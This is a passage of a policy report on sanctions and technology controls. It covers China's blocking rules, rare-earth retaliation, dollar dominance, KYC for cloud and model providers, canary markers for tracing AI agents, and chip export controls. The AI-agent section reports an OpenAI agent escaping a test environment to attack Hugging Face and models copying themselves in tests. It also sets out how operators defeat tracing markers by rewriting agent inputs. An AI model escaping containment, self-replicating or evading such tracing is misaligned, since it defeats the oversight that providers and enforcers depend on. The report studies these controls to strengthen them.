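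| Private lawsuits | Anyone harmed by compliance | Chinese parties harmed by compliance |

The Chinese order is much narrower. It leaves out two refineries that Washington sanctioned in 2020 and 2022, as well as the sanctioned ports that handle the oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) interprets this as part of a measured approach, since China could have used a newer, broader regulation instead.

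China's State Council, its cabinet, had issued that regulation on 13 April. As the law firm Reed Smith describes it, the government first decides that a foreign measure is an improper exercise of power outside the foreign state's territory. Nobody may then carry out the measure or help to do so. The government can put foreign organisations that promote the measure on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their property in China and stop Chinese companies from trading with them or sending them data. It can do the same to businesses they control.

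A second regulation that month restricts the collection of information about Chinese supply chains. Both regulations can therefore obstruct efforts to gather information as well as efforts to deny services. China first used the 13 April regulation on 15 May, over an EU investigation into whether subsidies had given Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, an unfair advantage. The European Commission had reportedly demanded records from Chinese banks, and the Chinese government barred everyone in China from helping. FATCA avoided this problem because the United States persuaded other governments to change their secrecy laws. Without such an agreement, even a request for records may put an enforcer's intermediary in breach of local law.

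### A bank with business in both countries

Suppose a Singapore bank has a subsidiary in Shanghai and a correspondent account in New York, and Hengli asks it to honour a letter of credit. The bank risks American secondary sanctions if it pays, but Hengli can sue it in China if it refuses because of the sanctions. Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) notes that a Chinese court could enforce a judgment against the bank's assets in China.

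The order appears not to cover American primary sanctions, so a bank in New York can still refuse the payment under Chinese law. This does little to help the Singapore bank. If it pays in dollars through New York, it may cause its American correspondent to violate sanctions, and if it pays in yuan, the secondary sanctions still apply.

The bank can ask either government for permission. China's ministry can exempt it from the order if it explains in writing why it wants to comply with the American measures and to what extent. The ministry has 30 days to decide. An exemption also protects the bank from private lawsuits under the rules, but the bank has to tell Beijing that it plans to drop a Chinese customer to get one. OFAC can instead license an otherwise prohibited transaction. Its licence for winding down business with Hengli expired on 24 May and required any payment to go into a blocked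 American account, so the money would have been of little use to Hengli. In a 2024 dispute, a European company had stopped paying a Chinese partner after an American designation. The company obtained an OFAC licence, and it paid after the partner had sued it in China.

Without a counter-order, a bank does best to drop a customer when its yearly profit π is less than *pA*, the chance of an American cut-off times the value of access. A counter-order changes the condition to

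$$\pi + qL < pA$$

where *L* is what the bank would lose in China for dropping the customer and *q* is the chance that it would suffer that loss. Suppose the customer brings in $5 million, access is worth $500 million and the chance of a cut-off is 2 percent. The bank expects to lose $10 million by keeping the customer, so it would normally drop it. If its Chinese business is worth $200 million and Beijing has a 5 percent chance of taking it away, dropping the customer costs $15 million, and the bank keeps it. If the chance is only 1 percent, dropping the customer costs $7 million and the bank obeys Washington. The size of the penalty on paper matters little if nobody expects the government to impose it, which was the weakness of the European statute in 2018.

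### What banks and courts have done

Chinese officials seem unwilling to make the country's largest banks defy Washington. Shortly before the ministry's order, China's financial regulator verbally told those banks not to make new yuan loans to the five refineries, according to sources in Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. The banks were to leave existing loans in place and wait for further guidance. The US Treasury had already warned two Chinese banks by letter about Iranian business.

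The two instructions serve different purposes, though they appear to conflict. The order lets a refinery sue a supplier or insurer that stops doing business with it, while the regulator's advice keeps China's main banks away from transactions that could lead to the loss of their dollar accounts. Small banks can handle the payments instead. Industry sources told S&P Global that Chinese banks with international business would probably avoid Iranian transactions despite the order.

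American banks face a more direct test in Chinese courts. In July 2023 Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40 million through two American correspondent banks to pay a Hong Kong oil supplier, but the money never arrived. Seven months later OFAC sanctioned the supplier, accusing it of being a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The banks then told Haiyue that they had frozen the funds or released them to OFAC. Early in 2026, before the May order, Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the full amount plus interest.

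Haiyue is not under sanctions. It is using the same method against American banks that the United States uses against foreign banks. If it wins, an American bank might have to freeze a payment in New York under American law and then pay the same amount in China. Both courts accepted the cases, which were still pending in mid-2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

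### Retaliation with rare earths

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. China makes about nine tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025, in retaliation for American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for several of these metals and the magnets made from them. In May its magnet exports were 1,239 tonnes, 73.4 percent lower than a year earlier, according to customs data in a report by S&P Global (2026).

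The shortage also forced some companies in Europe, which had not imposed the tariffs, to stop production. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) suggests this may have been a deliberate warning to Europe not to coordinate trade measures with Washington. The United States and China agreed to a temporary tariff truce on 12 May.

China announced much broader controls in October 2025, shortly after the United States had extended its export restrictions to companies owned by firms already on its restricted list. The following month, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year in exchange for China suspending the October controls (Jones Day, 2025). China recently extended its suspension, but only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April licensing rules were not part of the exchange, so China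 can still delay shipments to particular buyers. In June 2026 it denied export permits to ten American companies (Sadden, 2026).

A dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, went much the same way. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over the company's decisions. Four days later China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting certain products, which threatened European carmakers' supplies. In November the Dutch minister suspended the order, citing progress in talks with China, although a Dutch court kept control of the owner's voting rights.

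Retaliation therefore seems to have won China concessions on trade and technology. The evidence that it protects Chinese banks is weaker. China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against Washington's Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Beijing threatened in August to retaliate if Washington greatly expanded its new Iran sanctions on Chinese companies. But Washington was already avoiding sanctions on the largest Chinese banks long before China restricted rare earth exports.

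When China withholds exports, it also loses sales and gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers. RSIS's *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026) argues that China adjusts its controls carefully to limit this risk. Magnet exports had recovered to 5,238 tonnes by March 2026, and new Western producers still struggle to match Chinese costs. Few other countries have a comparable option. Iran's nearest equivalent is the Strait of Hormuz, where it has reportedly demanded tolls in yuan.

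### Is the dollar losing its power?

Central banks' reserves offer only weak evidence that the United States' heavy use of its financial power is causing other countries to abandon the dollar. The dollar's share of reserves with a known currency fell from about 71 percent around 2000 to 56.3 percent in mid-2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. But the yuan's share was only about 2 percent, and much of the dollar's loss went to currencies such as the Canadian and Australian dollars, whose governments usually support American sanctions. The IMF attributed more than nine tenths of the dollar's roughly 1.5-point fall in the second quarter of 2025 to exchange rates, which changed the value of reserves that central banks already held.

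Gold purchases are better evidence that a government wants to escape sanctions, because it can store gold in its own vaults. The European Central Bank estimated that gold made up about 20 percent of official reserves at the end of 2024, ahead of the euro at 16 percent. Central banks had bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year since 2022, when Western governments froze Russia's reserves, but part of the increase in gold's share came from its rising price.

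Payment data show little movement away from the dollar. In June 2026 the dollar accounted for 51 percent of payments by value over SWIFT and the yuan for less than 3 percent. The SWIFT figures somewhat understate the yuan's share because they exclude payments that banks arrange through CIPS without SWIFT. In currency trading, the dollar was on one side of 89 percent of transactions in April 2025, up slightly from three years earlier.

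Emter, Kuitunen and colleagues (2026), in *Global banking and geopolitics through time*, use confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements to measure how political conflict affects lending across borders. They sort countries into a bloc that votes like the United States at the United Nations, one that votes like China, and a non-aligned group. In slightly simplified form, their main model is

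$$\text{Credit}_{sdt} = \exp\left(\beta_1 B_{sd}P_t + \beta_2 N_{sd}P_t + \delta_{sd} + \tau_{st} + \phi_{dt}\right)$$

Here *s* is the lending country, *d* the borrowing country and *t* the quarter. *B* equals 1 if the two are in opposite blocs, *N* equals 1 if at least one is non-aligned, and *P* equals 1 from the start of 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The last three terms control for permanent features of each pair, such as distance, and anything that affects all of a country's lending or borrowing in a given quarter. The estimate of β₁ is −0.10, so credit between the blocs fell by about 10 percent relative to credit within them. Leaving Russia out did not remove the effect.

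Earlier conflicts had larger effects. Lending between the blocs fell by about 30 percent relative to lending within them after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and by almost 50 percent after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. As a check, the researchers also looked at the 2008 financial crisis and found no such split. Lending between the blocs did not catch up after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, although trade between them rose by 60 to 70 percent relative to trade within them. Emter and colleagues suggest that a loan requires more trust than a sale because the lender waits years for its money. If they are right, financial ties that sanctions help to break may not return when the sanctions end.

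These results give some support to the idea that conflict erodes financial power, but they concern a small part of the system. Lending between the two blocs was only 5 percent of cross-border bank credit in 2024, and it kept growing after 2022, though more slowly than lending within the blocs. Emter and colleagues found no sign that banks in non-aligned financial centres had begun acting as go-betweens. Their data cover loans and securities in all currencies, so they cannot show whether payments moved out of the dollar. The data also do not separate the effect of sanctions from that of the war.

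The better reading is that the dollar remains dominant while American power over some targets has weakened. A country can escape financial pressure even while most of the world uses the dollar, if enough banks and suppliers outside American reach keep its own trade going. In the earlier model, even a small alternative can remove much of an enforcer's power. Iran could sell to China through small yuan banks because China wanted its oil and made most of the goods Iran needed. CIPS would be much less useful to a country that trades mainly with Europe or the United States.

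A split between the United States and its allies would damage American financial power far more, since Clayton and colleagues' figures suggest that much of that power depends on those allies. Emter and colleagues warn that tensions within the Western alliance could have lasting effects on transatlantic banking. European banks already have the customers, currency and legal system to offer an alternative on a much larger scale than China yet can.

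## Cloud and model providers as a control on AI agents

An AI agent usually depends on one supplier for the server that runs its program and another for the AI model that plans each step. An operator who moves the agent to another country has to replace only the server and can keep using the same model, much as the Chicago firm found a new landlord but kept using dollars.

### What a running agent buys

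The agent's program, called the harness, needs little computing power and can run on the kind of small rented server that hosts ordinary websites. The model needs specialised chips, so many operators pay a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to run it and answer the harness's requests over the internet.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts their combined market share at two thirds, based on figures published in early 2024, and says they run about 60 percent of the world's AI data centres. Synergy Research Group's market share figures for the third quarter of 2025 were similar, with Amazon at 29 percent, Microsoft at 20 percent and Google at 13 percent.

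The market for hosted models seems more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spend on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. The estimate is rough because Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic and relied largely on a survey of American companies. It is also a poor guide to spending by customers in China. Still, the leading suppliers in both markets are American, so US authorities can reach them directly.

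### Know-your-customer rules for computing

Banks have to verify who their customers are under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose similar duties for companies that rent out computing power for AI. Their scheme would work in four steps:

1. The government sets a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations a customer performs.
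2. The provider works out each customer's total from the chip hours on its bills.
3. It verifies the identity of customers above the threshold, keeps records on them and reports any who match a high-risk profile set by the government.
4. The government can tell the provider to refuse or cut off a customer.

Egan and Heim see an advantage in controlling access to cloud computing rather than the sale of chips, because a cloud provider can end a customer's access at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad.

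Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, develop the idea into four roles for computing providers. They have the developers of the most powerful models in mind, but the roles can also be applied to agents:

| Role | What the provider does | What this could mean for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Stops an intruder from copying a model's files |
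| Record keeper | Keeps data on who used how much computing | Shows which account rented a server during an attack |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of their claims | Confirms that a real person or company holds the account |
| Enforcer | Limits or ends access | Shuts down a program that spreads like a computer worm |

Providers can keep records and verify customers' activities so that a regulator can see what those customers are doing, and they can deny service on its behalf. Heim and colleagues argue that providers could do much of this with information they already hold. A provider knows the account, the payment details and how hard its machines are working, so it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing the work has used. It would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data went into the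 training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

That limit matters more for agents. To the host, a server running an agent's harness looks much like one running a small online shop. The host may notice that the server contacts a model provider thousands of times a day, but many lawful applications do the same. The model provider sees the text of each request, which is far more revealing, but not what the agent does with the answer.

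### Why training thresholds miss agents

Neither proposal was designed for this problem. Egan and Heim do not cover inference, the running of a trained model. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models, though they think the four roles could help there too. Egan and Heim mention agents only in a footnote, which imagines software that acquires computing power for itself. They want providers to ensure that whoever receives the computing power is a legitimate legal entity.

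A rough calculation shows how far an ordinary agent would fall below a training threshold. Running a language model takes about

$$C \approx 2 \times N \times T$$

calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses (the numerical values it learned in training) and *T* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that it reads and writes. Suppose that an agent uses a model with 100 billion parameters and gets through 10 million tokens a day, which is a heavy workload. It performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations a day. The United States set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ in 2023, in an executive order that it has since revoked. The agent would need about 137,000 years to reach it.

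A much lower threshold would catch the agent along with a very large number of ordinary customers. An operator could also stay below it by splitting the agent's requests among several accounts, each of which would look like a small business's account.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, attributes the difference to the customers involved. Schemes for training deal with large, identifiable companies that commit to long-running jobs. Inference involves many small requests, often generated by software, and nobody has worked out how know-your-customer checks would work at that scale. The existing thresholds Ansari reviews, including the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, place no obligation on inference.

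Ansari also rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they run. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but they may not stop a determined opponent. None is adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. A user who retrains a model can remove restrictions built into it, but controls outside the model, such as closing an account, can survive retraining. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

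A scheme for agents would therefore have to check who opens an account, even if the customer buys very little computing. Some model providers already do part of this voluntarily. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for government-issued identification before giving them access to some of its more advanced models.

Universal checks would bring back overcompliance, because a host earns too little from a small customer to justify even a slight risk of losing its American business. A student in a country that banks consider risky may find it hard to rent a server. Closer monitoring also intrudes more on customers' privacy when it covers inference, because a model provider that monitors requests may be reading private conversations, while a host can count chip hours without learning what its customers are doing.

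### Tracing an agent to an account

An enforcer that finds an agent doing harm may not know which provider to approach. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test, but the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

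The victim of an agent sees its actions but not the account behind it. The model provider sees the account and the requests but not the actions. Chocron and colleagues propose to join these two views by planting a marker, which they call a canary:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the marker in something the agent will read, for example a reply to its message or a file on a server it is attacking.
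2. The body records when the agent read it.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to the model providers.
4. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window for requests containing the marker.
5. A provider that finds a match can warn or suspend the account, or identify its holder to the authorities under the appropriate legal process.

The method does not depend on where the agent runs. If an operator moves the harness from Ohio to a server abroad but keeps the same model provider, the marker still appears in that provider's records.

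The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as a made-up reference number. In tests where the operator did not try to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they planted in a conversation or a web server's response. But a code can be lost by accident when another program summarises a page before the model reads it.

An operator who knows about the method can remove such codes by having software rewrite everything the agent reads. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning. For example, the marker in a telephone call might be a combination of an angry caller, a particular topic and a particular habit of speech. The authorised body secretly chooses a few such properties from a longer list, and the provider reports any session where it detects enough of them.

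The table gives the results when the body chose five properties. The provider needed to find four of them for web pages and hacking exercises, and three for conversations.

| What the agent was doing | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewriting | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
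| Hacking exercises | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

General rewriting does little damage because it preserves the meaning. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of properties but not which ones the body chose, so it changes every one it finds. This worked well in conversations, which are short and show each property in only a few places.

Evasion also made the agents less useful. In a test with nine properties per conversation, targeted rewriting removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, and the provider still found 85 percent of the marked conversations. In separate hacking tests, targeted rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent in one case and from 31 to 9 percent in another. An operator can instead try to escape detection by discarding any session that contains too many of the listed properties, but the agent would have had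 to ignore 84 percent of ordinary conversations or 46 percent of ordinary web pages.

Wrong matches are a serious problem for large providers. If *N* sessions are active in the time window, each with a chance *f* of matching by accident, and a marked session has a chance *t* of matching, then after *r* separate tests

$$\text{expected wrong matches} = N f^{\,r} \qquad \text{chance of finding the agent} = t^{\,r}$$

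At a stricter setting for conversations, Chocron and colleagues report a *t* of 79 percent and an *f* of 0.2 percent. Testing 100,000 sessions once would then produce about 200 wrong matches. A second test with new properties would cut these to fewer than one but lower the chance of finding the agent to 62 percent. These two-test figures assume the tests are independent, which is optimistic because some customers' conversations may resemble the markers every time. A single match can start an investigation but should not be enough to close an account. Chocron and colleagues also want providers to review matches before acting on them.

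These results come from laboratory tests with synthetic conversations, stored web pages and fifteen custom hacking exercises. The error rate for hacking is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. In the web page and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Nobody has yet published a test on a large provider's live records.

The method also needs a provider that keeps records and answers requests honestly. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, when a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI hosts them. Chocron and colleagues say it does not cover agents whose operators run the model entirely on infrastructure they control.

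Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may be stolen or in a false name. KYC rules would help, because the provider would have checked who opened the account. Tracing would also make KYC rules more useful, because a provider with millions of verified customers still has to find out which one is running the harmful agent.

### What the law required in December 2026

Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud service while American rules kept Chinese buyers from purchasing them. It paid about $28,000 through an intermediary. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that this came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

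Renting the chips did not breach export controls. The US Commerce Department had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. As of spring 2026, American cloud providers also had no binding duty to verify their customers. The government has tried several ways to change this, but only one of the measures below is in force.

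| Measure | Latest step | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on foreign cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024, not final | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to identify foreign customers |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026, then sent to a Senate committee | The Commerce Department could control remote use of restricted technology |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse |
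| Rule on remote access to advanced chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies from foreign data centres needs a licence |

The January 2024 proposal is closest to what an enforcer would need for AI agents. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, wanted American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) explain that providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and try to identify each account's real owners. They would also have to report foreigners who trained large models, and the government could order them to close a dangerous customer's account.

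The proposal has stalled, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still lists it as unfinished. The identification duties come from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, while the reports on training come from a 2023 order by President Biden that has since been revoked. Ramzanali therefore suggests that Congress tell the department to finish the rule without the training reports. Dropping them would do little to weaken the rule as a control on agents, since the identification duties matter more for that purpose. But the proposal applies to services on which customers can run software they choose, so it would cover a company that hosts an agent and probably not one that only answers requests to its model.

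The Remote Access Security Act would let the government extend export controls to remote use that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*). The more modest Cloud Security Act would give companies legal clarity to report customers they suspect, its sponsors say in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

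Before Congress had finished legislating, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres must check who owns and controls their customers, and those already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

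The rule covers only customers that get a great deal of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The department counts data centres together if they share work as a single system. A Chinese company training a large model could easily exceed the threshold, but someone running a few agents would not.

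Other governments have not adopted a comparable rule for agents. The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the developers. China's rules on synthetic content, in force since January 2023, are stricter about identity and require providers to verify who their users really are, for instance through a phone number or identity card. A foreign enforcer could use this information only if China agreed to share it.

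### Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court

Sanctions already reach some customers through cloud companies. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 percent. A few days later Nayara's staff lost access to Microsoft's email and Teams services. Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month and said it was talking with the European Union about continuing them.

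The enforcer in this case was the European Union, although Microsoft is American and the customer was in India. A cloud company with a large European business has reason to follow European sanctions elsewhere too. But Microsoft also has a large business in India, and the lawsuit made it riskier to refuse a customer there, much as China's counter-order does for banks. Microsoft has not said whether it restored the service because of the lawsuit.

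In February 2025, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it during the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts can be true, since one concerns Khan and the other the court as a whole, but Microsoft did not say in its reply who disconnected him.

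Both customers looked for suppliers that foreign sanctions were less likely to affect. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian company, for email. In October 2025 the court was reported to be replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. In April 2025 Microsoft had tried to reassure European customers by promising to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. The promise does not fully protect an individual under sanctions, because Microsoft might lose and would then have to obey.

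A cloud company can therefore cut off a customer in another country within days. In both disputes, however, the target was famous and used its own name, so nobody had to work out who was behind an account. Both targets also had to move email and documents that people used every day. The operator of a small agent can give a false name and may need to move only a few files.

### Foreign providers, resellers and open-weight models

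An agent's host is probably easier to replace than its model. If *e* is 6, the earlier cost formula implies that losing suppliers with two thirds of a market raises the cost of an input by about 25 percent, while losing suppliers with 88 percent raises it by about 53 percent. Nobody has measured *e* for either market, and rented servers may be easier to substitute than a value of 6 implies. The American share of cloud computing is also above two thirds, because smaller American firms add to the share of the three giants. But a harness needs so little computing that the operator can choose from hosts in many countries, including some hosts with no American business to lose.

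Stricter American rules could send more customers to China's Alibaba and Huawei, which compete with American cloud companies in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Egan and Heim opposed completely banning Chinese users from American clouds, partly because a ban would encourage China to build up its own supply. Allison and Triolo also found unease among allies. French experts, for example, feared that American KYC rules would expose trade secrets and strengthen American dominance. Heim and colleagues conclude that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

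An operator can also keep using an American supplier through a reseller. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Access to models is simpler to resell than access to chips. The reseller opens an account in its own name and passes on requests from many customers, so the provider sees the requests but not who sent them. Such a reseller resembles the firms that opened merchant accounts for sellers of counterfeit goods.

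Tracing would still lead to the reseller's account, which the provider could close. If the reseller kept records, an enforcer might also learn who its customer was. But a reseller that deals in stolen accounts has little reason to keep them, and it can open or buy another account after losing one. The enforcer would then have to repeat the work, as the brand owners did with pharmacies.

Once an operator has downloaded an open-weight model, the provider can no longer withdraw it or read the requests sent to it. If the operator runs the model on rented chips, the host still has an account and payment details, but an operator with suitable hardware does not need a host. Researchers have also reported that some models can copy themselves to other machines in controlled tests, so closing one hosting account may not stop every agent.

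Criminals already use some of these routes. CyberScoop reported on 24 November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It did not say how many attackers used each route. Its findings suggest that open models are good enough for routine attacks.

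More ambitious operators have kept using the leading providers. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty organisations. The group could presumably have run an open model, but it chose a hosted one despite the risk of exposure. Anthropic was able to detect the campaign in September 2025, and ban the accounts as it identified them, because the group's requests passed through its systems. Such a group would have less reason to risk exposure if open models became better at long and difficult tasks.

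## Chip supply as a control on where AI agents can run

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers still had to get those servers from a supplier. The chips inside them come from a supply chain with very few companies at each step, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to control who may buy the best chips.

### Few suppliers at every step

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the huge numbers of multiplications that AI models perform. Making one requires four products or services that few companies can supply.

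| Step | What it contributes | Largest supplier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, Netherlands | 100% |
| Leading-edge manufacture | Turns silicon wafers into the most advanced processors | TSMC, Taiwan | About 90% |
| Accelerator design | Decides what the processor does and how fast | Nvidia, United States | Over 60% of computing power sold |
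| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix, South Korea | About 62% |

The design share is an early 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI, and the memory share is the research firm Counterpoint's figure for mid-2025. Both can shift within a year. Google and Amazon design many of the other accelerators, mostly for their own data centres, while Samsung and Micron make nearly all the remaining memory. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), TSMC's only rivals in advanced manufacturing as of 2023 were Samsung and Intel. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make even chips of a somewhat older generation at the time.

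American companies dominate only the design of AI chips. The lithography machines come from the Netherlands, most of the memory from South Korea and most of the finished processors from Taiwan, so to control the supply, the US government needs either its allies' cooperation or a law that applies in their territory.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose that a company in Singapore designs an accelerator and orders it from TSMC. The rule applies in four steps:

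1. TSMC's factory uses American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of the chip.
2. The finished chip therefore counts as a direct product of American technology, even if it contains no American parts.
3. The chip is fast enough to be on the US list of controlled advanced chips.
4. TSMC must get an American licence before sending it to a restricted country or buyer.

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959, but the United States used it sparingly until 2020, when it used the rule to cut Huawei off from chips made with American tools. It applied the rule to AI chips in 2022 and extended it to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*. The version for advanced chips now applies whatever country the chip is going to, and Morrison Foerster notes that the latest rules keep that scope.

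In theory, this power is harder to avoid than dollar clearing, but in practice it is harder to enforce. Two foreign banks can avoid dollar clearing by paying in yuan, while nearly every advanced chip factory, including those in China, uses American tools. But a dollar payment passes through a New York bank that can stop it, whereas a chip can go from Taiwan to Singapore without any American handling it. When the seller is Nvidia or another American company, it can refuse the sale. Otherwise the United States depends on the foreign manufacturer to refuse.

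TSMC has strong reasons to obey, because it needs American equipment and gets about three quarters of its revenue from customers in North America. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has much less to lose. It has already lost access to much of the American equipment it wants, and it makes processors for Huawei anyway.

A manufacturer that is willing to cooperate may still not know who it is really supplying. In 2024, analysts found a TSMC-made processor inside a Huawei accelerator. TSMC had made matching chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Like a bank dealing with a front company, TSMC could check its customer's name but not where its chips would end up.

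American rules now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave designers in countries that face licence requirements fewer ways to rebut this presumption.

### American rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the export of some AI models' files. The Biden administration issued the framework in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. The government formally repealed the framework, including the control on model files, on 19 November 2026.

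In between, the government relaxed its policy on sales to China. Since 15 January 2026, it has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips there case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) sets several conditions:

- The chip must score below 21,000 on the government's measure of processing performance and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory.
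- Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Iran and Russia.

The November rule then tightened controls elsewhere. It restricts remote access by Chinese companies and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. It also includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further export controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American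 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The table shows how the rules treat different buyers. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

| Buyer | H200 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| German company's data centre in Germany | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| American company's data centre in Malaysia | No licence, but the exporter must report | No licence, but the exporter must report |
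| Company in China | Licence, decided case by case | Licence, normally refused |
| Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused |

The restriction on remote access can also apply to any of these data centres. A foreign manufacturer is normally exempt from US export law if American parts make up only a small share of its product, but it cannot use that exemption for a server it knows will go to a data centre covered by the restriction.

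Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China under these licences, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, though it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Congress may soon restrict sales further. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

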